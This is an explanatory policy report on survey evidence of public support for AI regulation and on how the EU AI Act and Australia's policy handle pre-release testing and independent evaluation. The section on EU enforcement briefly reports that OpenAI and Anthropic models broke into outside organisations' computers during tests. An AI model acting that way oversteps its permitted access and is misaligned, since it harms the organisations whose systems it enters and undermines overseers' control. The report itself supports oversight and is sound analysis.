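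Many of the other 40% of Italians may have had no firm opinion. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Social Europe, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries by the pollster Mandate, in which 45% of Italians gave a neutral or "don't know" answer about the merits of AI. The figure was also 45% in Hungary, 44% in France, 43% in Poland and 41% in Germany. The article concludes that Europeans want rules for AI, not bans. That may well be true, but the article only gives figures on people's use and opinion of AI, not on their support for rules.

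People who are undecided about AI have good reason to want someone to check it, and more use for a check than people who have already decided to reject it. But their answers may also depend more on how a question is worded, so small differences between countries shouldn't carry much weight.

In the 11-country survey, researchers described different effects that AI might have in the workplace and asked how strictly governments should regulate it. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI eliminated jobs without making firms more profitable, and it fell sharply when the scenario also included new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario affected opinions across the political spectrum, including among radical-right voters.

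These questions were about jobs, and opinions on dangerous chatbots might change less easily. Even so, the experiment is a reason for caution about questions that don't mention consequences. People who heard Eurobarometer's interviewers read out "carefully regulated" may have imagined anything from mass unemployment to minor paperwork.

### Should the government decide what is safe?

Researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch programme that studies algorithms and public values, came closer to asking about an official verdict on safety. In April 2025 they surveyed 6,961 people aged 18 to 70 in the Netherlands, Denmark, the United States, Brazil, Japan and South Africa. The research agency Glocalities ran the survey online and matched each country's sample to its population by age, gender, education and region.

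AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that people in all six countries wanted the government to decide when AI is safe or unsafe, and didn't want companies to develop AI free of government restrictions. It found no notable differences between countries. It describes these results in words and a chart without quoting percentages, and adds that many people had mixed feelings about how to regulate AI. Dutch and Danish opinion therefore seems to favour a government role, but the majorities may not be as firm as the 94% in both countries who supported careful management of AI in Eurobarometer.

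The AlgoSoc result is better evidence of support for outside checks than anything in the published Eurobarometer findings, because a government that decides whether AI is safe has to assess it somehow, most obviously by testing. The result does not show whether people want the government to make that decision before a chatbot is launched or after it has done harm.

The question was also about the government, while the other academic survey was about an independent authority. Someone could support both, for example by wanting ministers to set the standard and an independent body to apply it. Others may want one and dislike the other, but two separate surveys can't show how many.

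AlgoSoc found that respondents preferred regulation of high-risk AI only. The AI Act legally defines high-risk systems, but most respondents will have used the everyday meaning, and people could easily disagree about whether it fits Tern's chatbot. The chatbot looks harmless as a tool for writing birthday poems. It becomes a high-risk system once someone discovers the hospital code, which might not happen until after the launch if nobody tests it. A rule that applied only to systems already known to be dangerous would not cover it before then.

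The researchers also asked people to choose three things that AI regulation should protect. Human rights came first in every country. National security ranked above economic well-being in the Netherlands and Denmark, but below it in the other four countries. Dutch and Danish voters might therefore be receptive to testing AI for cyberattack skills, though respondents who chose "national security" could equally have been thinking of dependence on foreign technology.

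### Does the Commission ask questions that suit it?

The Commission proposes Europe's AI laws, pays for surveys about AI and quotes the results in its policy documents. Critics can reasonably ask whether it chooses questions to get the answers it wants.

Some of Eurobarometer's wording supports its critics. In the 2024 question on workplace rules, interviewers asked how important each rule would be "in addressing risks and maximizing the benefits" of digital technologies. This assumes that the rules would do both, which many employers would dispute. The question mentioned no drawbacks for any of the five rules. Several were also close to the aims of the Platform Work Directive, an EU law on managing workers by algorithm that the Commission had proposed. When the results came out, Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's vice-president for skills and jobs, said that Europe already had a strong basis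 of rules.

But the same survey contained questions that could embarrass the Commission. Two-thirds of people agreed that robots and AI would destroy more jobs than they created. Only 48% wanted wider use of robots and AI outside the workplace, and 43% were against it. The Commission published these results two days after the end of a summit in Paris in February 2025, where its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had said that Europe should embrace "a way of life where AI is everywhere". Interviewers also never tell people beforehand that the survey is for the Commission, so respondents have little reason to flatter it.

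The 2026 question was fairer than most because it included a drawback for each side, in similar language. The result was not especially convenient for the Commission, because the survey came out just as the European Parliament approved changes that eased parts of the AI Act. Asked whether it was ignoring public opinion, the Commission told The Brussels Times that the changes made the rules simpler and friendlier to innovation, and strengthened protection by banning apps that create fake nude images.

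Vague survey questions suit any sponsor that may want to change its policy later. This one lets the Commission quote the 80% if it tightens the AI Act, or say that careful regulation doesn't have to be complicated if it simplifies the Act.

The academic surveys also found public support for regulation, so the majority in favour of it in Eurobarometer is unlikely to be a product of the Commission's wording. The academics have policy views of their own. AlgoSoc criticises the EU's move towards lighter rules, and Sacchi and Buzzelli want regulation that protects workers. But they asked about institutions that the Commission left out of its 2024 questionnaire. The Commission also didn't ask respondents whether the EU's existing rules were too weak or too strict, or whether anyone should check a model before its release.

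With more than 26,000 interviews, Eurobarometer is unusually well placed to show the Commission how much of the support for independent AI testing depends on the tests not delaying releases. Verian could ask half the respondents whether independent testers should have to check every new general-purpose AI model before its release. It could ask the other half the same question, adding that the check would delay the release by six months. About 13,000 people would get each version, so even a difference of two or three points across the EU would be unlikely to be chance.

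## What EU law requires before an AI system is released

Under the AI Act, the developers of many AI systems must test them before release, but most may do the testing themselves. An outside body must approve certain medical devices that contain AI and some systems that identify people from their faces or voices. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind Tern's chatbot, needs no outside approval, but the European Commission can demand to test it and can order it off the market.

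### Which systems need a conformity assessment

The Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, education, policing and biometrics (identifying or sorting people by physical traits). Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device or a toy, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check.

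A developer can decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. The developer must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Software that puts CVs into a standard layout might qualify for this exemption. Listed systems that profile people, such as software that ranks job applicants, are always high-risk.

Tern's chatbot does not need a conformity assessment, even though it can write code for attacking a hospital. Whether a system needs one depends on what its developer intends it to do, and Tern sells the chatbot for general use.

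### A hiring tool

From December 2027, for example, a firm that wants to sell software for ranking job applicants must meet the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. It must also test the software before selling it, against measures and thresholds it has set in advance.

The firm might decide that, among equally qualified people, the tool should shortlist women at no less than 90% of the rate for men. If the tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the rate for women is 80% of the rate for men, so the tool fails and the firm has to improve it. If the firm had set the threshold at 75%, the same tool would have passed. The Act requires the threshold to suit the tool's purpose but doesn't give a figure.

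The firm then carries out its own conformity assessment, known as internal control. *Annex VI* to the Act sets out three checks:

- the firm's system for managing quality meets the Act's requirements
- the technical documentation shows that the tool meets them too
- the way the firm designed the tool, and plans to monitor it after sale, matches the documentation

If the firm is satisfied, it signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the tool and registers it. National authorities can later ask for the documents and penalise the firm if the tool breaks the rules. But no outsider has to test the tool before employers use it on applicants.

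The same procedure applies to every listed use except biometrics, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. Developers of biometric systems may use internal control only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, which is an organisation, often a private company, that a government has authorised to check products. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*.

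The Commission could require outside checks for hiring tools too. VDE, a German technical association and product tester, notes that the Commission can extend these checks to other high-risk uses through a delegated act, which is secondary law that doesn't need the full legislative process.

### A medical device

EU law on medical devices already requires a notified body to check most diagnostic software, such as programs that look for tumours in breast scans, before it is sold. From August 2028, the notified body will also check whether the software meets the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment.

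Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines how the manufacturer manages quality, then reads the technical documentation. It can have full access to the training and testing data, and it can ask for more evidence. For example, if the manufacturer has tested the software only on scans from two large hospitals with new equipment, the notified body could ask for tests on scans from older machines.

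If the notified body isn't satisfied with the manufacturer's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model only if it has tried all other reasonable ways of checking and they weren't enough. If the training data falls short of the Act's requirements, the manufacturer has to retrain the model and apply again. After approval, the notified body carries out periodic audits and may test the software again.

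This is approval regulation, because the manufacturer can't sell the software without a certificate, which the notified body can refuse. But it doesn't guarantee independent testing, because a notified body that finds the manufacturer's own tests convincing can approve the software without running it.

The manufacturer also chooses and pays the notified body. Jacobs and colleagues report that other scholars have criticised this arrangement, which gives a notified body the same reason to be lenient as an auditor with a few large clients. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which vets organisations that check products. Their main complaint is about which products the AI Act covers. A product counts as high-risk only if older safety law already required an outside check. Lawmakers often wrote those laws with physical dangers in mind, so a product whose AI creates new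 dangers can still escape the Act's checks.

Some high-risk products can also avoid an outside check. Certain product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. Manufacturers keep this option when they add AI, provided they also follow standards covering all the AI Act's requirements. The Act's conformity assessment does not apply to cars.

### The computing threshold for general-purpose models

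The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which are so advanced or so widely used that they could do serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ (ten million billion billion) calculations.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the figure is:

calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

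The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. If Tern's model has 150 billion parameters and Tern trained it on 12 trillion tokens, the total is about 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. With 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 0.9 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold, even though the model might be almost as good at writing attack code. The threshold is based on how much computation was used in training, not on what the model can do.

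The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on evidence such as their test results and number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception.

*Article 55*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Under an introductory note to the Act, developers should do this particularly before a model first goes on the market, through "internal or independent external testing". A company can therefore comply with the Act itself by having only its own staff test the model.

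### External evaluators in the Code of Practice

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with the rules on general-purpose models. Its commitment on independent testing is stronger than the Act's. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test each model with systemic risk themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. The evaluators must have enough access, information and time. They must consider dangers including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI.

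The Code allows two exceptions. A company need not use external evaluators for a particular danger if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed. The company must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant tests of dangerous abilities, and must not know of any other difference that would make it riskier. This is reasonable for a minor update, but if nobody has discovered that the old model can write the hospital code, Tern could use that model as the safe comparison for a new one with the same fault.

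The other exception is for a company that looks for evaluators early enough and can't find suitable ones. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. If nobody suitable comes forward, Tern must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risks, but it can still launch in March.

Tern also makes the final judgement about whether the risks are acceptable. It has to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of launch, but it doesn't have to wait for the Office's approval.

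OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. *Article 55* requires companies that don't follow the Code to show the Commission that they comply with the AI Act by "alternative adequate means", which need not include external evaluators. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". A company that breaks its promise to use external evaluators therefore hasn't automatically broken the law, though the AI Office would have good reason to ask how else it was complying.

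### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Office can now demand documents and information, test models, and require developers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

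The Office may test a model in two situations, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The first is when a developer's answers to a request for information are not enough to show whether the developer is complying. The second is when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In either case, the Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Act doesn't require the Office to test every new model.

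If the European Commission decides to test an AI system, it can get much better access than most outside testers have. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request the source code, the weights and any level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off the logs that would record what the testers were doing.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. When choosing them, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. That could rule out some of the best-qualified people, because few people specialise in this kind of testing and developers hire many of them.

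The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market while it investigates, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. If a whistleblower told the Office in February that Tern had found the hospital code and planned to launch anyway, the Office might be able to stop the launch. If Tern had failed to notice the code, the Office probably wouldn't know of any reason to stop the launch.

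### How it has used these powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties to evaluate and test, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web.

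OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests from the EU AI Office, after their models broke into outside organisations' computers that summer. The Office had found the documents that the two companies voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

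In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, there was no public sign that the AI Office had tested, restricted or recalled a model, or fined a developer. The Office had been an enforcer for only four months, and it would normally ask for documents before taking stronger action.

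It is also unclear how far the Act applies to the break-ins, and Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree. One likely reason is that the break-ins happened during tests, and the Act excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. But the Commission says in its *General FAQ* that the rules can cover a model used inside a company if that use is essential to a product or service the company sells. So a developer that uses an unreleased model to write the software behind its chatbot might have to follow them.

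Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 doesn't specify timing. A developer could argue that a model it hasn't put on the market is still research and therefore outside the Office's authority. The power to prevent a launch suggests that the Commission expects to act before release in at least some cases, but nobody has tested this in court.

Staffing also limits the Office. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is roughly one person for each developer that received a request for information, and far fewer people than the AISI has on its technical staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026)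 in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

### The omnibus changes

The duties for hiring tools and other listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to delay them as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU technology laws. The duties would instead begin after the Commission had confirmed that technical standards and other help for companies were ready, or by final deadlines at the latest.

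The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, preferred fixed dates. They reached a compromise in May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and adopted it in June. The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
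| AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Companies can plan more easily around fixed dates. But these dates match the final deadlines in the Commission's plan, so the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

Some systems will never need an assessment. If the hiring firm starts selling its tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it can still sell it in 2030 without assessing it under the Act. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives firms another 16 months to qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

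The omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's conformity assessment. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

Not all the changes weakened the Act. The omnibus kept the duties for general-purpose models and banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the systems lack adequate safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The omnibus also gave the AI Office more control over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including the power to inspect the company's premises. If such a system needs an outside conformity assessment, the Office must arrange it before the system goes on sale. This requirement doesn't apply to chatbots in general, and it will mainly affect biometric systems because the Office's role excludes most AI in regulated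 products.

### Was the delay justified?

The European Union gives two main reasons for the delay in the new law: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. These delays made compliance more expensive for companies than expected. The Commission had heard such complaints in consultations during 2025, including from a panel of small businesses. Supporters also argued that simpler rules would make European companies more competitive.

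高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcing the Act, although the deadline had been August 2025.

More than 100 civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights, warned in November 2025 that the wider omnibus would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They feared that the EU was giving up hard-won protections in the name of simplification, which AI CERTs' *EU Omnibus Spurs Conformity Assessment Struggle on High-Risk AI* calls a "stealth rollback". Campaigners also opposed the Commission's plan to stop registering systems that developers had exempted from the high-risk rules, because the public could not then find out which systems were exempt. They largely succeeded, as Parliament and the Council kept the register, though with less information in it.

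The case for delay is strongest for systems that need a certificate from a notified body, because a manufacturer can't get one if too few of these bodies have the right expertise, however safe its product is. The case is weaker for hiring tools, which their makers assess themselves. Without standards, a firm would have been less sure how accurate its tool had to be, but it could still have tested whether the tool treated men and women equally. Yet hiring tools got the longer delay, 16 months compared with 12 for medical devices. Patients also have more protection during the delay, because notified bodies already check diagnostic software under medical device law. Job applicants can rely on discrimination and data protection law, but those laws don't require the AI Act's assessment before a hiring tool goes on sale.

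### How much of this is independent testing?

| System or model | Who must check it before release | Can an outsider refuse approval? | When the AI Act's duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Its developer | No | December 2027 |
| Biometric system | Its developer, or a notified body if the developer hasn't fully applied standards | Only if a notified body is involved | December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software | Its manufacturer and a notified body | Yes | August 2028 |
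| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Its developer, plus external evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | No, but the Commission can block it in an urgent case | Since August 2025 |

Before release, the Act mostly requires developers to assess their own systems rather than have them tested independently. Where it does require an outside assessor, the assessor often checks the developer's tests and documents and may never run the system.

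For the most capable models, independent testing before release depends largely on companies' promises, as it does in Britain. Unlike Britain, the EU can force a company to hand over a model if it refuses. The EU has not publicly done so yet, whereas the British government's AISI has tested many models with companies' consent. A new model could therefore go on sale in the EU after the AISI has tested it, even if no EU official has.

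Eurobarometer found that 80% of Europeans think AI needs careful regulation. If they want official tests of every major model, the Commission could go some way towards that under present law by asking for access to a new model whenever the developer's report leaves doubts about its safety. It would need many more than 36 people to do this without delaying releases.

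## Australia: opinion on an AI regulator and the decision on mandatory guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed making developers test high-risk AI systems and all general-purpose models before release. Fifteen months later it decided to rely on existing laws instead. Surveys before and after that decision found that large majorities supported a regulator and strict rules, even when the question mentioned slower innovation.

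### A regulator like the one for medicines

The University of Queensland and Ready Research ran the first Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA) from 18 January to 5 February 2024, with funding from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. Many people in the effective altruism movement consider advanced AI a threat to human survival, and several of the survey's questions were about catastrophe and extinction.

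The researchers questioned 1,141 adults from an online panel, with quotas for gender, age and state. They then estimated how answers varied by sex, age, state and education, and used the 2021 census to work out how many Australians belonged to each combination. This corrects for a sample with too few older men without degrees, for example, but not for differences between older men who join survey panels and those who don't.

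In this survey, 86% wanted a new government body to regulate AI, according to an article by the researchers in Startup Daily. The researchers compared this body to the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in Australia. A company generally needs the TGA's permission before it can sell a medicine, so a true equivalent for AI could stop Tern from launching its chatbot in March. But the TGA also monitors products after they go on sale, and some respondents may have just pictured a trusted public agency. The question did not include any drawbacks of such a body.

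Many of the people who wanted a regulator also supported developing AI. Of all respondents, 86% wanted a new body to regulate AI and about 40% supported developing it, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter of the sample held both views (86 + 40 − 100 = 26).

Support for testing looks much lower in a question that asked people to choose the government's top three priorities for AI. At least one in four chose audits to make sure models are safe before release. The most popular priority was preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. Audits are one way to prevent such outcomes, so people who chose that priority may have used their other two choices for something else, such as protecting jobs.

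The University of Queensland's *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* also reported that two-thirds of Australians would support pausing AI development for six months so that regulators could catch up. One of the researchers later wrote that they didn't know whether the answers would have changed if the survey questions had made clearer what people would lose.

### Ten years' delay

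The second SARA survey, in 2025, asked about such losses directly. Noetel (2026), who led the survey, reports results from 933 Australians in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* but doesn't say who funded the survey.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Will the government regulate AI too little or too much? | 74% too little, 26% too much |
| Should it put managing risks or driving innovation first? | 72% managing risks |
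| A ten-year delay in advanced AI, to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% support |
| A 50-year delay | majority support |
| A 1% risk of catastrophe, in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | half would refuse |

Ten years is a far longer wait than British or European pollsters have mentioned, but respondents had to assume that the risk was 5% and that waiting would cut it by 90%. This large benefit may be why a ten-year delay was more popular in 2025 than a six-month pause had been in 2024, although the two surveys had different samples and wording. People who would accept a long delay to prevent a catastrophe might still oppose a delay of months for a regulator to check a chatbot that was probably harmless.

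The 74% and 26% add up to 100%, so people with no opinion apparently had to choose a side. Some of the 74% may have had only a slight preference.

Noetel also reports that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and calculates that the actual risk is at least 4,000 times higher. Flying kills about 150 people a year, so this implies around 600,000 deaths a year from AI. The aviation figure comes from counting crashes, but the AI figure relies on forecasts of catastrophes that haven't happened, so the size of the gap depends on how far one trusts the forecasters. The 94% is still good evidence that people want very safe AI.

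Nine in ten people said that safeguards such as mandatory safety tests for the most advanced systems and independent audits would increase their trust in AI. Almost the same share, 90%, said they would trust AI more if Australia had an AI safety institute working to understand the risks. Such an institute can study risks without having any power over companies. Respondents either didn't notice this difference between an institute and mandatory tests or thought both would help, so ministers could cite the survey to support an institute, and campaigners could cite it to support compulsory tests.

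### Strict, balanced or minimal rules

The polling firm Talbot Mills surveyed 2,004 adults online in August 2025 and 2,010 in January 2026 for the Minderoo Foundation, a partner in Diffusion's British poll. The foundation had a political purpose. The August 2025 report advises the foundation that concern about children is the "most fruitful territory" for making the case that government should act.

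People chose one of three approaches. The strict option was rules to limit risk "even if it slows innovation". The balanced option was clear rules that would protect people but still allow innovation. The minimal option was for the government to leave AI to the market and regulate only if problems arose.

| Preferred approach | August 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 28% | 36% |
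| Balanced approach | 61% | 53% |
| Minimal rules | 4% | 5% |
| Unsure | 7% | 5% |

Unsurprisingly, the balanced option won, since it promised protection without hindering innovation. In focus groups before the first survey, most participants also preferred balance but had little idea what it would mean in practice.

Talbot Mills then asked those who chose balance which way they leaned. With these leanings included, 69% favoured strict rules and 22% minimal ones in January, according to the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). About a third of those who had chosen balance leaned towards minimal rules, so not everyone in the middle supports strict regulation. Excluding the undecided, 76% favoured strict rules, close to the 72% and 74% in SARA's either-or questions. Talbot Mills and SARA used different samples and wording, but both found that about three-quarters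 of Australians prefer caution when they have to choose.

Support for strict rules rose by eight points in five months. Chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about three points. The government announced its decision against mandatory guardrails between the two surveys, but this probably didn't cause the rise, because in January only 9% of people had heard of the government's new AI plan or its safety institute.

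Neither choice was about who should test AI. In August, 81% agreed with a statement about requiring AI to be proven safe and ethical, similar to the British results on proof of safety. In January, when the firm asked who should be most responsible for managing AI's risks, 38% said the government and 27% said technology companies. Unlike the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, the question did not offer an independent regulator as an answer. Without prompting, some focus-group participants had suggested an authority to oversee AI.

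Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) reports on further focus groups held in May and June 2026. It describes participants who didn't fully trust the government but thought companies had too much to gain to be left to regulate themselves. They supported using independent experts to inform the rules. This is weaker than support for an independent regulator, because experts who inform rules may have no power to enforce them.

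*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, reports that half of Australians use AI regularly and 65% expect a range of benefits from it, but that trust and acceptance are low. It concludes that Australians need stronger safeguards before they fully embrace AI. KPMG has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it advises companies on managing AI. As in Britain, people use AI without trusting it, though they might use it for more important tasks if they trusted it more.

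### The ten guardrails

The government was already planning a law when the first of these surveys came out. In January 2024 it concluded that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. That September, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten mandatory guardrails in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The department cited the first SARA survey as evidence that the community expects governments to make AI safe.

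The fourth guardrail would have required organisations to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market and to monitor it afterwards. Makers of general-purpose models would also have had to test them adversarially for dangerous abilities. The ninth would have required companies to keep records for the authorities and to tell the government when they trained very large models that might develop such abilities. The tenth would have required a conformity assessment, before release and periodically afterwards, to certify that the system met the other guardrails.

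Whether a system was high-risk would have depended on the harm it could do to people's health, safety or rights, to particular groups, or to society as a whole. Software that decides from a CV whether someone is suitable for a job would have counted as high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not.

The department proposed to apply the guardrails to every general-purpose model, since nobody can foresee all the ways people will use one. The proposal was stricter than EU law, which doesn't require a conformity assessment for Tern's chatbot. It also had no computing threshold, so Tern couldn't have avoided the duties by training a slightly smaller model. But the department was still asking whether some models should face fewer duties.

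The proposal would have made pre-release testing compulsory in Australia, but not necessarily independent. It left open whether the developer, an outside body, or a government agency or regulator would carry out the assessment, and the department suggested that this might change over time, depending on how many qualified assessors there were. If Tern had assessed its own chatbot and missed the hospital code, it could have certified the chatbot and launched on time.

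The government also did not commit to a new regulator. It offered three ways to put the guardrails into law: amending the rules for each sector, passing a framework law and changing existing laws to match, or creating a single AI Act for the whole economy. The consultation lasted a month, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024, *Taking responsibility*).

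### Why the government changed its mind

The government dropped the idea of mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan, announced on 2 December 2025, and will not introduce a standalone AI Act, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*.

In 2024 the department called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. *Keep Australians safe*, the department's safety chapter in the plan, describes existing laws as "robust". It gives three main reasons for relying on them: most are technology-neutral, meaning they apply to a harm whatever technology causes it; existing regulators know their own sectors; and the government can pass narrow laws where it finds gaps, as it did when it criminalised sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. A Treasury review had also found that consumers have the same protection for AI products as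 for other goods and services.

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, said that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort. According to Noetel, it feared that badly designed rules would slow innovation and waste the productivity gains that AI could bring.

As in Britain, the case for relying on existing regulators is stronger for AI with one clear purpose, such as the medical device software the TGA already oversees, than for a general-purpose chatbot. Neither privacy law nor discrimination law requires Tern to check whether its chatbot can attack a hospital. The department itself had identified this problem in 2024, when it wrote that Australia had few rules aimed at developing AI, unlike those for gene and nuclear technology.

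The international case for a law had also weakened. The department wanted rules that matched those of other countries, because foreign companies build most of the strongest models and would find a separate Australian system costly. Its 2024 paper pointed to the EU's AI Act and the British government's promised AI bill. By December 2025 the bill hadn't appeared and the European Commission had proposed delaying some of the Act's duties. Australia has fewer people than the EU or Britain, so a company facing a unique Australian test could delay its launch there without losing much. Still, this is mainly an argument for copying another country's tests or accepting their results, which would cost companies less than a separate Australian test.

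The government did not rule out regulating later, and its plan says it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more is needed. Six ministers promised to legislate a digital duty of care in the Australian Government's 2026 joint statement, *AI Consumer safety priorities*. The duty would require AI companies to build in safety and deal with potential harm in advance. Tern might have to test its chatbot to meet it, but the statement doesn't mention compulsory tests, outside assessors or approval before launch.

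### The AI Safety Institute

Ministers announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, a week before the National AI Plan. The institute has A$29.9 million in funding, according to The Educator's *National AI Plan announced*. It opened on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*.

Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department. It tests new models, advises regulators and works with other countries on safety. It has in-house specialists and technical partners, including CSIRO (the national science agency) and the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for cybersecurity. It has taken part in joint international tests of AI in different languages and of the risk that AI agents will leak data or commit fraud. By the time of the ministers' joint statement, it had begun its own safety tests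 of advanced systems.

The institute works with leading developers under memorandums of understanding and, like its British counterpart, relies on their consent. It lists no power to demand a model, fine a company or stop a launch. The Centre for Future Work's *Government light touch regulation* points out that it is "not a regulator, nor even a statutory body". No Act of Parliament created it, so a future government could close it without asking Parliament to repeal one.

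If the institute found the hospital code in Tern's chatbot, an existing regulator could act only if Tern had broken a law the regulator enforces. Otherwise, Tern could still launch the chatbot.

In January 2026, Talbot Mills told respondents that the institute would build expertise, coordinate the government's response and support regulators, then asked whether it would be effective. Although 57% said yes, only 12% expected it to be "very" effective. Respondents weren't told that companies could refuse to cooperate, which might have made some of the 57% less confident.

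### Replies to the case against new rules

Noetel's main reply to the Productivity Commission is that distrust holds back AI more than regulation does. Only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure AI is safe. When asked in SARA what stops people using AI, 57% mentioned privacy and 32% said they didn't trust the companies that make it. If Noetel is right, strict tests could increase the use of AI and the productivity gains the Commission wants.

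The argument is plausible, but these answers don't prove it. People aren't always good at predicting what would change their behaviour, and someone worried about privacy might not feel reassured by a test for cyberattack skills. The Commission's opposite claim, that rules would slow adoption, also needs evidence. The effect on adoption depends heavily on the rule, because a six-week test of a few advanced models would affect far fewer businesses than paperwork for every company that uses AI.

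Others object that the plan puts economic opportunity first. In comments collected by Scimex, academics noted that safety appears only in the last three of the plan's nine actions, and feared technology companies would conclude that profit could come before safety. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) report that the government also scrapped its planned advisory body of AI experts. Such a body could at least have told ministers publicly when existing laws were no longer enough.

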